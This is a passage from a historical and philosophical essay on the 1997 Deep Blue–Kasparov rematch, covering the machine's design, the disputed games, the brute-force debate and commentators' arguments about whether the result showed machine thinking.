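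For the rematch, the team therefore gave chess knowledge priority over chip speed, though they still roughly doubled the speed. They revised the chip to recognize more features of a position, including some that no chess book mentions because only a computer would need to be told about them. They also made the weight of each feature adjustable in software so they could correct weaknesses between games, as they did during the 1997 match.

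The grandmaster Joel Benjamin joined the project full time in August 1996. He and other grandmasters played against the machine, and when it made a mistake, they and the team tried to put the problem into words. Campbell recalled that this was not always enough, because some problems were hard to fix once the instructions were on a chip.

### New York, 1997

Kasparov won the first game of the rematch. Deep Blue's 44th move, shifting a rook to the far end of the board, made no sense, and it resigned after Kasparov's reply. Hsu explained in his book *Behind Deep Blue* (2002) that the move was caused by a bug. The program had selected a different rook move that would have prolonged the game. The fault involved the control of thinking time and could produce a random move. It had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game. Hoane fixed it on the night of Kasparov's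 win.

The statistician Nate Silver later suggested that Kasparov had mistaken the random move for a sign of very deep calculation, which undermined him in the games that followed. Campbell also thought the move might have led Kasparov to misjudge the machine. Hyatt, who had written the chess program Cray Blitz, accepted that there had been a bug but called the rest "idle speculation", which seems fair. The position was already lost before the move, and Kasparov's own complaint was about the second game.

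In that game Kasparov chose a closed position, where programs usually played badly, and Deep Blue slowly restricted his pieces. Benjamin called the result chess, as opposed to computer chess. Kasparov was sure that any computer would use its queen to win material on move 37. Deep Blue moved a bishop instead, and he saw in the move what he later described as a very human sense of danger.

The log suggests that what looked like intuition to Kasparov was a response to a drop of 0.23 in the machine's score. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), Schaeffer and Plaat thought the machine had calculated that the queen move won material but gave Kasparov too much in return. Hyatt argued that the queen move didn't win a pawn at all. When he gave the position to his later program Crafty on newer hardware, it also chose the queen move at first, but found a problem with it after about six seconds and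 switched to the bishop move within half a minute. In both accounts, the search was deep enough to find the reason for the bishop move.

Eight moves later Kasparov resigned. By the next day, analysts on the internet had found that he could apparently have forced a draw by checking White's king endlessly. His assistants waited until he had drunk a glass of wine with lunch to tell him. Kasparov thought about it for five minutes and accepted that he had missed a draw.

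Kasparov then asked how a machine that could find the bishop move could overlook an easy draw, and suggested after the third game that a person might have intervened. Campbell was livid, and IBM rejected the accusation. Schaeffer and Plaat pointed out that one would expect this difference between the two moves from a search program. Deep Blue could search far enough to find the problem with the queen move, but the drawing line ran a few plies too deep, and Kasparov had missed the draw too.

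His complaint about the conditions was better founded. IBM was both his opponent and the sponsor, and it paid the supposedly neutral officials. It didn't give him the full printouts he asked for, and according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, it released the detailed logs only after decommissioning the machine. Withholding them was a poor response to a charge of cheating, but it isn't evidence that IBM cheated. Kasparov eventually withdrew the charge, writing in his memoir *Deep Thinking* that he was wrong and owes the team an apology (quoted by dkl, 2021, in *Deep Blue*, a computer chess forum discussion). By then ordinary commercial programs had long been able to reproduce Deep Blue's best moves.

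The next three games were draws, so the score was level before the last game. Kasparov had missed at least one win in the fourth game and failed to win from a good position in the fifth. In the sixth he had Black and played a defense he rarely used. On his seventh move he pushed a pawn to attack a White knight. Deep Blue gave up the knight for a pawn, which left Kasparov's king stuck in the center, blocked in by his own pieces. He resigned after White's 19th move, less than an hour into the game.

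The pawn move was a known mistake. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played two standard moves in the wrong order, and the look of horror on his face supports this. Hsu believed Kasparov had played it deliberately, because the programs he knew could not handle the knight sacrifice properly. A program of that time would calculate that the sacrifice lost a knight for no immediate gain, so it would probably retreat. If Kasparov reasoned this way, he was right about how a search would handle the position, but Deep Blue did not use search to choose this move. According to Lichess' *Kasparov's ruin*, the team had added this line to the opening book the day before. Deep Blue played the most famous move of the match by looking up an entry that people had written, as in Shannon's imaginary dictionary of chess positions.

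### What six games can show

Kasparov's rating was about 2815. Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6 against him corresponds to a performance rating about 60 points higher, or 2875, but Hsu wrote that nobody could take this figure too seriously after so few games.

A player can win a six-game match without being the stronger one. If two players are exactly equal, and each game has a 50 percent chance of being drawn and a 25 percent chance of going either way, a given player will score at least 3.5 out of 6 in about 39 percent of matches. In a similar model, a player who is 100 rating points weaker will do so in about 10 percent of matches. These models treat the games as independent, which is doubtful because Kasparov said the second game had damaged his concentration for the rest of the match.

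Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess overall but failed to use his chances. They noted that Deep Blue had not shown how it would do against other leading players, whose styles might have suited it less. Campbell had expected a drawn match, even going into the last game. Further games would have settled the question, but IBM declined a rematch, saying it had reached its goal. Hoare recalls in *King toppled by knights in the quest for computing holy grail* that the company took the machine apart and it never played again.

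The match is weak evidence that Deep Blue was better than Kasparov, but strong evidence that a machine with no ability outside chess could play at about his level, because a much weaker player would have been very unlikely to keep the score so close over six games. In private tests, a small version of the machine, with the chips attached to a single workstation, scored better than three to one against the grandmasters on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. Hsu took that to mean the small version's strength was above 2700, enough for the world's top ten.

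### Was it brute force?

IBM's company history page *Deep Blue* attributes the machine's success to "brute force computing power". In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who had commented on the match for the audience, likewise credited "brute calculating ability". His co-authors, Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata, thought that most of the improvement since 1996 had come from chess knowledge.

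Simon and Munakata's argument was partly arithmetical. Each extra ply multiplied Deep Blue's work by perhaps four or five, so a machine twice as fast could look at most half a ply further. Going by measurements made with Belle and Fritz, that is worth somewhere between 35 and 125 rating points. The two match scores imply a gain of nearly 180, but neither score is a reliable measure of strength, so the comparison is weak evidence. Simon and Munakata relied more on the grandmasters who watched, all of whom noticed a change in the quality of play. Neither Simon nor IBM was disinterested, because Simon had been arguing for knowledge and selective search since the 1950s and IBM had parallel computers to sell.

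Hsu describes a better test, made possible by a hardware fault. Early in 1997 the fault slowed a single chip to between 7 and 14 percent of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial programs ran on a personal computer. The team played the chip against two of those programs, and it won all ten games. With speed roughly equal, those wins are hard to explain by brute force, and the difference must have come mostly from what the chip did with each position. Over 40 games, most of them at higher speeds, the chips scored 95 percent. Hsu warned that these results were weak evidence of strength against people, because the chips kept exploiting the same weaknesses in the commercial programs.

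The design of the chip is also evidence against the label. The evaluation function used about 66,000 logic gates, compared with 52,400 for generating moves, and the slow evaluation alone filled almost half the core of the chip. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position. The team could have made the system two to four times faster with more work on the software, but they chose to spend the time on chess knowledge. The evaluation function had about 8,000 features, according to the team's 2002 paper. Many were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, but others, such as the one for king safety, combined a good deal of information.

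Deep Blue's search became selective beyond a certain depth, so it was not purely brute force as chess programmers use the term. The software handled less than 1 percent of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the search depth, and it chose which lines to search further. In the last few plies, the 1997 chips could also discard moves that looked irrelevant, which a pure type A (brute-force) program never does.

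This is quite different from what Hsu had recommended six years earlier. In his contribution to the panel *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), he argued for an almost "knowledge-free" chess machine. Strong players had repeatedly adjusted Deep Thought's evaluation function, with little benefit and occasionally some harm, because they brought their prejudices along with their expertise. Hsu proposed that experts should only tell the program which features matter, such as isolated pawns, and that statistics from a database of good games would determine how much each feature was worth.

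By 1997 the team was doing nearly the opposite. Hsu planned to include every evaluation term from the chess books in the chip, and a grandmaster worked full time on improving it. The team tried to set the terms' weights automatically, by looking for values that would make a shallow search predict grandmasters' moves, but this was very difficult with so many weights, and the results served mainly as guidance. Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher whose program had learned to play backgammon at the level of the best players, also helped with the tuning. The team still set most of the weights by hand.

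The contrast is smaller than it appears, though, because the machine Hsu described in 1991 would also have depended on human knowledge. Experts would not have set its weights, but people would have supplied the list of features, and the grandmasters' games were themselves a form of human knowledge. Some of Hsu's distrust of experts also survived in the adjustable weights. He wrote that they meant he didn't need to play chess well, only to know whether a feature was important.

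The team's statements make clear that speed was essential. After the 1996 match, Tan told Horgan that the project was not artificial intelligence, because chess programs do much better when their makers treat the game as computation and leave out judgment and intuition. Hoane added that techniques meant to mimic human judgment had "failed miserably". Hsu emphasized knowledge, but he also listed search speed as an apparently necessary condition. The core of Deep Blue's method can therefore fairly be called "brute force", though this does little to explain why the machine beat Kasparov in 1997 after losing to him in 1996.

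How much Deep Blue knew about chess depends on what counts as knowledge. Its chips contained many of the principles that I. J. Good had expected a strong program to need, such as rules about where rooks belong. But it used them only to score positions, and it could not have answered a simple question about bishops like the one Ernest Davis had in mind. It applied them to billions of positions for each move, while Simon and Munakata estimate that a grandmaster almost never considers more than a thousand. Dreyfus had argued that a programmer who cuts short the definition of "danger" will get a program that plays crudely. Deep Blue's team did reduce the definition to a weighted sum, but the search made up for much of what the sum left out.

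## What did commentators in 1996 and 1997 say the result showed?

Many of the best-known comments on Deep Blue date from February 1996, when Kasparov had just won the first match 4–2 and people were reacting to his loss in the opening game. Most of the main positions were already in print when Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997.

The disagreement is easier to follow with three statements in view, which cannot all be true:

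- Playing chess at world-championship level requires thought.
- Deep Blue played at about that level.
- Deep Blue did not think.

Few people disputed Deep Blue's strength, so commentators had to give up either the claim that chess at that level requires thought or the claim that Deep Blue didn't think. Shannon had described almost the same choice in 1950. TIME's *How Hard Is Chess*, written while the 1997 match was level, presents the case for a thinking machine as a question. If no person can play chess without thinking, shouldn't we conclude that Deep Blue thinks too, and may even be a genius? This inference is doubtful because a machine may not need to think to play chess, even if people do.

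### Chess without thought

Douglas Hofstadter said "I used to think chess required thought" and that he now realized it didn't. He was quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times article from the week after the 1996 match. He still regarded Kasparov as a deep thinker, but he thought chess could be played without deep thinking, the way one can fly without flapping one's wings.

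Although Kasparov had won that match, Hofstadter abandoned the premise of his 1979 prediction because of the progress chess computers had made over the previous ten years. This was sensible, because a machine that could only play chess had been level with the best player in the world after four games. It is hard to see why general intelligence would be unnecessary for reaching that level but necessary for gaining the last few rating points.

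He now ranked chess below the arts. He called it intellectual but said it lacked the deep emotional qualities of music, which deals with mortality, resignation and joy. He would find it terrible if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level.

Hofstadter's conclusion depends on the assumption that Deep Blue didn't think. If thinking means general intelligence, he hardly needed to argue for this, because Deep Blue plainly had none. If thinking means something more modest, such as working out a good move from what one knows, he was assuming what others denied.

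John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley who rejects the possibility of mechanical thought, told the same newspaper that chess is mathematically trivial. Both players have perfect information, so every position has an optimal move and the game is solvable, unlike football or war. He thought a machine that plays chess better than people was no more important than a pocket calculator that adds better than they do.

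Searle was right about the mathematics, but I. J. Good had pointed out in 1968 that an optimal move is no help to a player who can't find it. The philosopher Tim van Gelder illustrated the difficulty in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997) with a sheet of paper. If it could be folded 100 times, the pile would reach about 800,000 billion times the distance to the sun. Each fold doubles the thickness, while each move by either player in chess multiplies the number of possible sequences by 30 or more.

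Perfect information alone doesn't make a game easy for a machine, since the board game go has it too, and go programs were still weak in 1997. The comparison with a calculator is also flawed, because a calculator follows a procedure that guarantees the right answer, apart from rounding, whereas Deep Blue had to rely on estimates. In the second game of the rematch, it allowed a line of play that would apparently have let Kasparov draw.

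Searle also made an argument that doesn't depend on how hard chess is. He said that human intelligence requires consciousness, and that Deep Blue does not worry about its next move or about whether its wife is bored by the length of the games. He may be right, but the same argument would apply to an unconscious machine that could do everything people do, so the result of any chess match is irrelevant to it.

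Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, thought computers were no smarter than they had been the day before the match. He asked what the new arbitrary measure would be, and suggested a computer that plays go or one that can fill in a tax return without getting audited. Selmer Bringsjord published "Chess Isn't Tough Enough" in *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), AAAI's collection of workshop papers on the match.

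### Intelligence made of blind parts

Herbert Simon said in the same February 1996 article, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." He held that human thought consists of a great capacity for recognition and an ability to search selectively, and he saw some of this in Deep Blue, mixed with brute force. He admitted that he had not foreseen how much brute force would matter, but he thought the mixture was similar to what people use, in different proportions.

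The facts only partly support him. The article explains that Deep Blue could recognize and discard useless moves. But three weeks after the match, Chung-Jen Tan told Horgan that the machine searched all moves up to 12 plies deep and some lines further. Apart from alpha-beta pruning, it was selective mainly in which lines it extended, though its evaluation function did a kind of recognition.

Deep Blue also examined far more positions than Kasparov. IBM published a list of ten differences between the players, which Yergin (2005) copied into a chess forum in *A Blast from the past*. It gives 200 million positions a second for Deep Blue and at most three for Kasparov, a factor of about 67 million. Simon could still call this a difference of degree, but then much weaker programs think as well. He accepted that, saying that any computer thinks to some degree when it has a sense of where to look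 for an answer. By that definition, the match against Kasparov wasn't needed to settle whether machines think.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, told his students after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He admitted the mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott 1997), the long version of a New York Times article of 14 May 1997. He then disputed the common argument that Deep Blue had no intelligence at all because it only searched blindly through millions of moves.

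McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, because otherwise some of the intelligence is left unexplained. Each neuron in the brain carries out tiny operations that are not intelligent on their own. He concluded that the calculations of a truly intelligent computer would look as blind as Deep Blue's.

He applied this to chess masters. Suppose a master's skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 others that he has studied. The right one just occurs to him, and people call this insight. A computer that did the same would check the 10,000 positions laboriously and in plain view, and people would call it mechanical, although it reached the same result. When people objected that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second, McDermott asked how they knew, since people are unaware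 of most of what goes on in their brains. (He didn't think that grandmasters search as Deep Blue does, only that their method would look just as blind on a computer.)

This answers the objection but gives no positive reason to call Deep Blue intelligent, because a pocket calculator has blind parts too. The test is what the parts can do together, and on that McDermott mostly agreed with the critics. He thought intelligence was essentially breadth, the ability to react creatively to many kinds of situations. Deep Blue could win a game, but it couldn't recognize a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game afterwards. He settled on calling it a "little bit" intelligent, because he thought it knew a great deal about a very narrow area.

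McDermott and Hofstadter used the same comparison to reach opposite conclusions. McDermott wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. He compared thinking to flying, whereas Hofstadter had compared it to flapping, which is one way of staying in the air. The comparison can't settle who was right, because each had already decided whether "thinking" refers to a method or a result.

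At the end of 1997, Van Gelder rejected both the alarmists, who saw Deep Blue as the first of many superhuman minds, and the people who dismissed it as an idiot savant. Those who dismissed it argued that its search was mindless and that it was useless at everything except chess. Van Gelder traced the second point back to Descartes, who proposed to tell people from machines by their conversation and their range of skills. Deep Blue would have failed that test at once, since it couldn't even play checkers.

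Van Gelder disputed the charge of mindlessness. He argued that there are too many sequences of moves for any machine to play well by search alone, so a program must ignore nearly all of them, using rules of thumb drawn from human experience. He was right that Deep Blue contained a great deal of human knowledge, but it used that knowledge mostly to score positions and much less to choose which lines to examine.

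Van Gelder answered Descartes by arguing that there are several kinds of intelligence. Formal intelligence works in well-defined, self-contained domains such as chess and formal logic. Common sense works where nobody can say in advance what will be relevant. For example, the right reply to "How are you doing?" depends on who is asking, in what tone, where and when. Deep Blue had a good deal of formal intelligence but no common sense. A critic who accepted all this but preferred to reserve the word "intelligence" for common sense would be disagreeing only about terminology. Van Gelder expected computers to acquire common sense eventually, but thought it might take centuries.

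### Dreyfus and Dennett on television

On 12 May 1997, the day after the last game, The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer on US public television brought together Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's adviser on computers. Dreyfus called the result a significant achievement in rapid calculation, but said it had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent in the world people live in. He argued that chess is isolated from the rest of human life and, like arithmetic, has rules that a programmer can write down completely. A fast enough computer can therefore search enough of the possibilities to find good moves, whereas nobody can list the possibilities in everyday life.

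Dennett replied that the skeptics were starting to move the goalposts, and that Dreyfus had been sure thirty years earlier that no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus denied this. He quoted his 1965 sentence about amateur chess, which he said described the programs of the time, and said he had always held that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. Dreyfus had never ruled out machine chess, but his 1965 report was far more pessimistic about digital computers than he now suggested.

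They also disagreed about intuition. Dennett thought that people speak of intuition when they don't know how someone does something, and that Deep Blue would seem very intuitive to anyone who didn't know how it worked. He expected researchers to find out how people cope with everyday life and to reproduce that in a computer too. Dreyfus answered that the obstacle was more than a current lack of knowledge. People have bodies, move forward more easily than backward, and get angry when insulted. He argued that they don't know such things as a list of facts, and that this background determines which facts are relevant. He thought nobody could spell it all out for a computer.

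Friedel reported that Kasparov cared only about performance. If a curtain hid the opponent, people would call the play intelligent if they found a person behind it, but number crunching if they found a box. Dennett agreed with Kasparov and said that Deep Blue was certainly capable of trying to trick him. In reply, Dreyfus accepted performance as the standard but asked for performance in the everyday world, outside a closed, formal domain.

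Dennett and Dreyfus were closer on this point than they sounded. Dennett described chess programming as an offshoot of the most interesting work in artificial intelligence, largely for Dreyfus's reasons. He preferred Cog, a humanoid robot he was working on at MIT with Rodney Brooks and others, because he too thought real intelligence needs a body. He challenged Dreyfus to name something Cog would never do. Dreyfus said it would never understand natural language if its makers gave it symbolic rules, but that he saw no reason why a computer that simulated neurons should not be intelligent. They disagreed about whether anyone could put everyday understanding into rules, which a chess match couldn't settle.

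In a 2007 article in MIT Technology Review, Dennett argued that Kasparov's brain was itself a massively parallel search engine with outstanding methods for pruning unlikely branches. He wrote that crediting Kasparov with insight only means that Kasparov doesn't know how the good moves come to him. Dennett concluded that there was not yet any evidence that Kasparov's methods were very different from Deep Blue's. This goes too far, because Chase and Simon's memory experiments had provided such evidence without relying on what players say about themselves. Dennett himself acknowledged that the two searches must have had dramatically different shapes.

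Dennett also made fun of a New York Times editorial of 10 May 1997 that suggested uniquely human qualities machines might lack, including creativity, consciousness, courage and "even the ability to be intimidated by Deep Blue". He wondered whether that last ability was really one of our prized qualities.

### Davis's idea after the rematch

Ernest Davis had written after the 1996 match that Hofstadter's prediction had failed but that his idea about stepping outside a system was right. Besides the question about the bishop, Davis listed others that Deep Blue could not answer, such as what checkmate is, and whether there is a position in which White can mate if it is White's move and Black can mate if it is Black's. Such positions exist, for example when each side has a queen, supported by a pawn, ready to land directly in front of the enemy king. Deep Blue would have found the mate for either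 side at once, but it had no way to consider chess positions in general.

Kasparov's account supports Davis's explanation of the 1996 result. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, written for TIME after his victory, he said he had avoided giving the machine any concrete goal to calculate toward. When it couldn't win material or attack the king, it played aimlessly. Once, when he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening, the machine could not relate the new position to similar ones in its database and failed to find a good plan. A person would have judged the change meaningless. Kasparov thought his biggest advantage might have been that he could work out the machine's priorities and it could not work out his.

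Kasparov prepared for 1997 in the same spirit. His *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH* gives the conventional wisdom about playing computers, which was to avoid early confrontations, play slowly and wait for the machine to misjudge a position. This worked perfectly in the first game but not in any later one. His assumptions about the machine then began to mislead him. He resigned the second game because he trusted its calculations, and he may have lost the sixth by assuming that it would not sacrifice a knight. Stepping outside the game helps only a player who understands the opponent, and Deep Blue had changed since the 1996 match in Philadelphia.

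People had made those changes, and they too had stepped outside the game. IBM conceded in its list of differences that Deep Blue could not evaluate an opponent's weaknesses and that only the team could alter its play, between games. Campbell told Horgan that the rules had already allowed the team to fix weaknesses in the program during the 1996 match, but that they had not done so. In 1997 they did make adjustments. Arguably, both sides used abstraction, but Deep Blue's came from its makers.

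This defense of Davis is limited, because the machine got no such help during a game and still played competitively. Davis had allowed that a player who can abstract might lose at chess to a machine that can't, and the rematch showed that this can happen. His broader claim about creativity and adaptability concerns what happens when the task changes, and the task didn't change in either match.

Some commentators thought the machine had acquired something like understanding. The Christian Science Monitor's *What Deep Blue Taught Kasparov*, an opinion article of 16 May 1997, credited Deep Blue's improvement to a shift toward "conceptual understanding". The team had added more knowledge of strategy, but neither the old version nor the new one could have answered Davis's questions.

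Others besides Davis expected human advantages to matter. Schaeffer and Plaat report that most experts predicted Kasparov would score at least four points out of six in the rematch. Science Musings (1996), a newspaper column from March of that year, predicted that machines would beat Kasparov easily when they learned chess as people do, by playing novices and then increasingly skilled opponents. Fourteen months later, Kasparov narrowly lost to a machine that had not learned chess this way.

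### Racing fruit flies

John McCarthy, one of the losers of the 1968 bet with David Levy, thought that computer chess had succeeded as a sport at the expense of science. McCarthy (1997) recalled in *AI as Sport*, a book review in Science of 6 June 1997, that the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence in 1965. *Drosophila* is the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly and what they learn from it applies to other species. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated since 1910 on breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast fruit flies.

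McCarthy took the amount of computing that Deep Blue needed, many millions of times what a human player does, as a measure of how little anyone understood about intelligence. He listed three human abilities that chess programs lacked and that programs would need for harder problems:

- People examine only promising moves. Early programs did so too, until programmers switched to examining every move.
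- People notice that a move resembles one that failed in a parallel position. An early Soviet program could reject moves on these grounds unless something in the new position spoke for them. Its successors rejected the same moves millions of times apiece.
- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyze each separately and then consider how they interact. Programs treated the board as a whole.

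McCarthy imagined chess on a board of 8 squares by 32 to show why dividing a position matters. He thought people would play almost as well as on a normal board, while programs would be unable to search deeply. A rough calculation supports his view of programs. If the wide board offers four times as many moves, 120 instead of 30, then the 36 billion positions Deep Blue could search in three minutes would cover about 10 plies under perfect pruning, instead of nearly 14. Losing four plies would put Deep Blue at about the depth Belle reached in the early 1980s. But McCarthy may have been too optimistic about people. Masters seem to remember patterns in particular places on the normal board, and some of those patterns would be useless on a wider one.

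McCarthy acknowledged that chess programs played better once they stopped selecting which moves to consider. But this didn't carry over to go, where a player can have up to 361 moves to choose from, so even a computer has to be selective. He thought go programs were weak because nobody knew how to make them divide the board effectively.

Tan defended the project to Horgan as one of several ways in which IBM was learning to use parallel processing on complex problems. IBM also compared chess to scheduling an airline's 570 planes, of 25 types, to 150 destinations, in a list of frequently asked questions that McCarty (1997) copied to an academic discussion group in *Deep Blue and human intelligence*. Deep Blue may well have helped with such problems, but that doesn't answer McCarthy's complaint, which was about the study of intelligence.

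He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second a move on a single model of computer, so that programmers would have to compete on ideas. He admitted that such research was hard to fund. In the 1970s he explained to a manager at the US Defense Department's research agency how a student's program for finding checkmating combinations contributed to pattern recognition in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support in his dissertation.

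### Awe and alarm

Kasparov wrote that he could smell "a new kind of intelligence across the table" in the first game of the 1996 match, when Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. He might have offered the same sacrifice himself, because it broke up Black's pawns and opened the board. But he saw no forced way for Deep Blue to win the pawn back, and he believed no computer would give one up for such general advantages.

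He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated every line as far as the recovery of the pawn six moves later, so for the machine the move was not a sacrifice. Six moves by each side is 12 plies, the depth that Tan gave for the full search.

Kasparov then asked whether a move is intelligent if a computer makes it for completely different reasons from a person. He said he had no time to answer this during the match, but his later games suggest that the reasons matter. Players who agree on one move for different reasons will disagree in other positions, and he won by finding positions where Deep Blue could not calculate its way to a clear goal. He eventually credited it with some signs of a weird, inefficient and inflexible intelligence. In 1997 he was even more impressed by the quiet bishop move in the second game, which he thought might mark a revolution worth a Nobel Prize, although it too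 had come from an ordinary search.

The newspaper columnist Charles Krauthammer was alarmed by both matches. After the first, he wrote in TIME that Kasparov's loss of a single game was "species-defining". He predicted that with more computing power Deep Blue would win 6–0, and that people would then stop bothering to play machines. Kasparov had said that quantity had become quality in Deep Blue, and Krauthammer compared this to the way enough neurons together produce thought.

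In the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), Krauthammer argued that the deciding game of the rematch was not very illuminating, because Kasparov had merely mixed up his opening moves. The second game frightened him. Grandmasters said they would have taken the machine for a great human player, so Krauthammer declared that it had passed the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. He conceded that it had passed only for chess, which he called "a very big caveat". The caveat is bigger than he allowed, because the test is demanding precisely because Turing's questioner can bring up any subject. If the questioner can only make chess moves, a machine needs only to play chess in a humanlike way.

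Krauthammer was also struck by Campbell's remark that one can never know for sure why Deep Blue chose a particular move, and by the possibility that it might choose differently if it faced the same position again. He did not call this free will, but he thought it went well beyond the predictability of a calculator. Both features have fairly mundane explanations. A search covers billions of positions, too many for anyone to review, and Hsu told Horgan that the parallel search introduces some randomness. Being too complicated to trace step by step is not a sign of intelligence, since the same is true of the weather.

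Other observers were impressed. Chabris (1997), a former editor of the American Chess Journal, wrote that the match showed Deep Blue to be one of the greatest chess players of all time, though six games are little evidence for that claim.

### IBM's denial

IBM played down its own machine more than almost anyone. In its list of frequently asked questions, which McCarty copied on 10 May 1997, the day before the last game, IBM answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. It explained that earlier designs had not been very good at mimicking human thinking and that there was no formula for intuition, so Deep Blue relied more on computing power. IBM described the machine as less "intelligent" than the stupidest person.

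Members of the Deep Blue team expressed similar views. Hoane said Deep Blue was not an artificial intelligence project in any way. Campbell told Horgan in 1996 that chess playing had no bearing on whether computers can think. Tan said that people call a problem AI before they understand it, and that once they really understand it, they can reduce it to an algorithm.

AI researchers were annoyed. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, a workshop paper written before the rematch, Korf (1997) objected that IBM had equated artificial intelligence with the simulation of human thought, when the field had always been broader. Deep Blue's main method, alpha-beta search with an evaluation function, was one of AI's earliest techniques and had been developed mainly for problems like chess. IBM gave some credit to expert systems, citing the opening book, but Korf pointed out that the book is a table of moves,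 not a set of rules. Larry Taylor, an AI researcher, wrote more bluntly in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* (Taylor and Bringsjord 1997) that IBM should not take the victory away now that "we" had won.

Korf suspected that IBM avoided the term because artificial intelligence had acquired a bad name, partly through broken promises such as that of a computer chess champion within ten years. Van Gelder thought that the company did not want the public to see it as Dr. Frankenstein. Both were guessing, but either motive would make sense for a company using the match as publicity. Korf was right if "artificial intelligence" means the research field and its methods, but IBM was right if the term means humanlike or general intelligence, which most visitors to IBM's website probably had in mind. In its company history, IBM now presents the victory as heralding a future in which supercomputers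 and artificial intelligence could simulate human thinking.

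## Was the new view of chess a fair correction or a change of standard after the fact?

Hofstadter's prediction, the result of the rematch and the design of the machine lead to three statements that cannot all be true:

- Any machine that can beat anyone at chess has general intelligence.
- Deep Blue could beat anyone at chess.
- Deep Blue did not have general intelligence.

Most commentators gave up the claim that unbeatable chess requires general intelligence. That reasoning is sound if there are good grounds for believing both that Deep Blue played chess at that level and that it lacked general intelligence.

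Deep Blue's six games against Kasparov in 1997 showed only that it played at about his level, not that it could beat every human player. Later programs showed that a computer could, because no person could beat them.

The grounds for denying Deep Blue general intelligence have to be independent of the match. Such grounds existed before the first game and would have held even if Kasparov had won 6–0. The chips could only generate and score chess positions, and Davis had listed simple questions about chess itself that the machine could not answer. Someone who argued instead that Deep Blue can't be intelligent because it has only won at chess, and chess needs no intelligence, would be assuming the conclusion.

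An invented example shows how much the result should have changed a believer's mind. Suppose a reader of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* was 80 percent sure that a champion chess program would need general intelligence. If that claim is true, a machine that only plays chess has almost no chance of matching the champion, say 1 percent to allow for a fluke in a short match. If it is false, suppose there was a 50 percent chance that somebody would build such a machine by 1997. By Bayes' rule, the reader's confidence after the match should fall to (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 7 percent, so staying at 80 percent would be bad reasoning.

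The argument is much weaker if it is about "thought" rather than "general intelligence". Deep Blue's narrowness shows that it didn't think only if thinking requires breadth, and Simon denied that it does. Hofstadter had his own reason for disagreeing with Simon. He held in Chapter X that look-ahead programs had not learned to think on a higher level, but that view comes from a theory of what thinking is, which a chess match can't test.

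### Why chess had looked like a sign of wide ability

Until the 1970s, every strong chess player was a person and therefore had general intelligence. No one could tell from this whether a machine would also need general intelligence to play well, because there were no strong nonhuman players to compare.

Among people, better chess players tend to score a little higher on tests of mental ability. The psychologist Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies with about 1,800 participants in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (2016). Chess skill had an average correlation of 0.24 with reasoning about unfamiliar problems, general knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring 0.24 gives about 0.06, so differences in ability account for about 6 percent of the differences in chess skill. For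 a player known only to be one standard deviation above average in chess, the best estimate of mental ability is 0.24 standard deviations above average, or less than four IQ points.

The correlation between reasoning and chess skill was 0.32 among young players but 0.11 among adults, and 0.32 among players without a rating but 0.14 among those with one. Perhaps quick learners get ahead early and years of practice count for more later. Most of the less able players may also have given up by then, which would shrink the correlation among those who remain.

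In people, chess skill correlates with wider ability because they learn chess with the same brain they use for everything else. Deep Blue had no such shared system, so its chess skill was no evidence of wider ability. Similarly, grip strength is a modest sign of general health in people but not in a mechanical vise.

### The AI effect

Commentators who played down chess as a sign of intelligence in 1997 could be accused of being ready to do the same to anything a machine had just done. The tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it is known as the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers or solve simple, fairly informal problems, there was a "chorus of critics to say, 'That's not thinking'" (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2016).

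The computer scientist Larry Tesler had put the idea more briefly in about 1970. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but in his *CV* Tesler gives the original as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version is about which research gets the label "AI", and it fits Tan's remark that people call a problem AI until they understand it. Tesler was instead describing human pride. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

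Hofstadter printed the popular version in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "Tesler's Theorem", so he knew of the pattern when he made his chess prediction in the same book.

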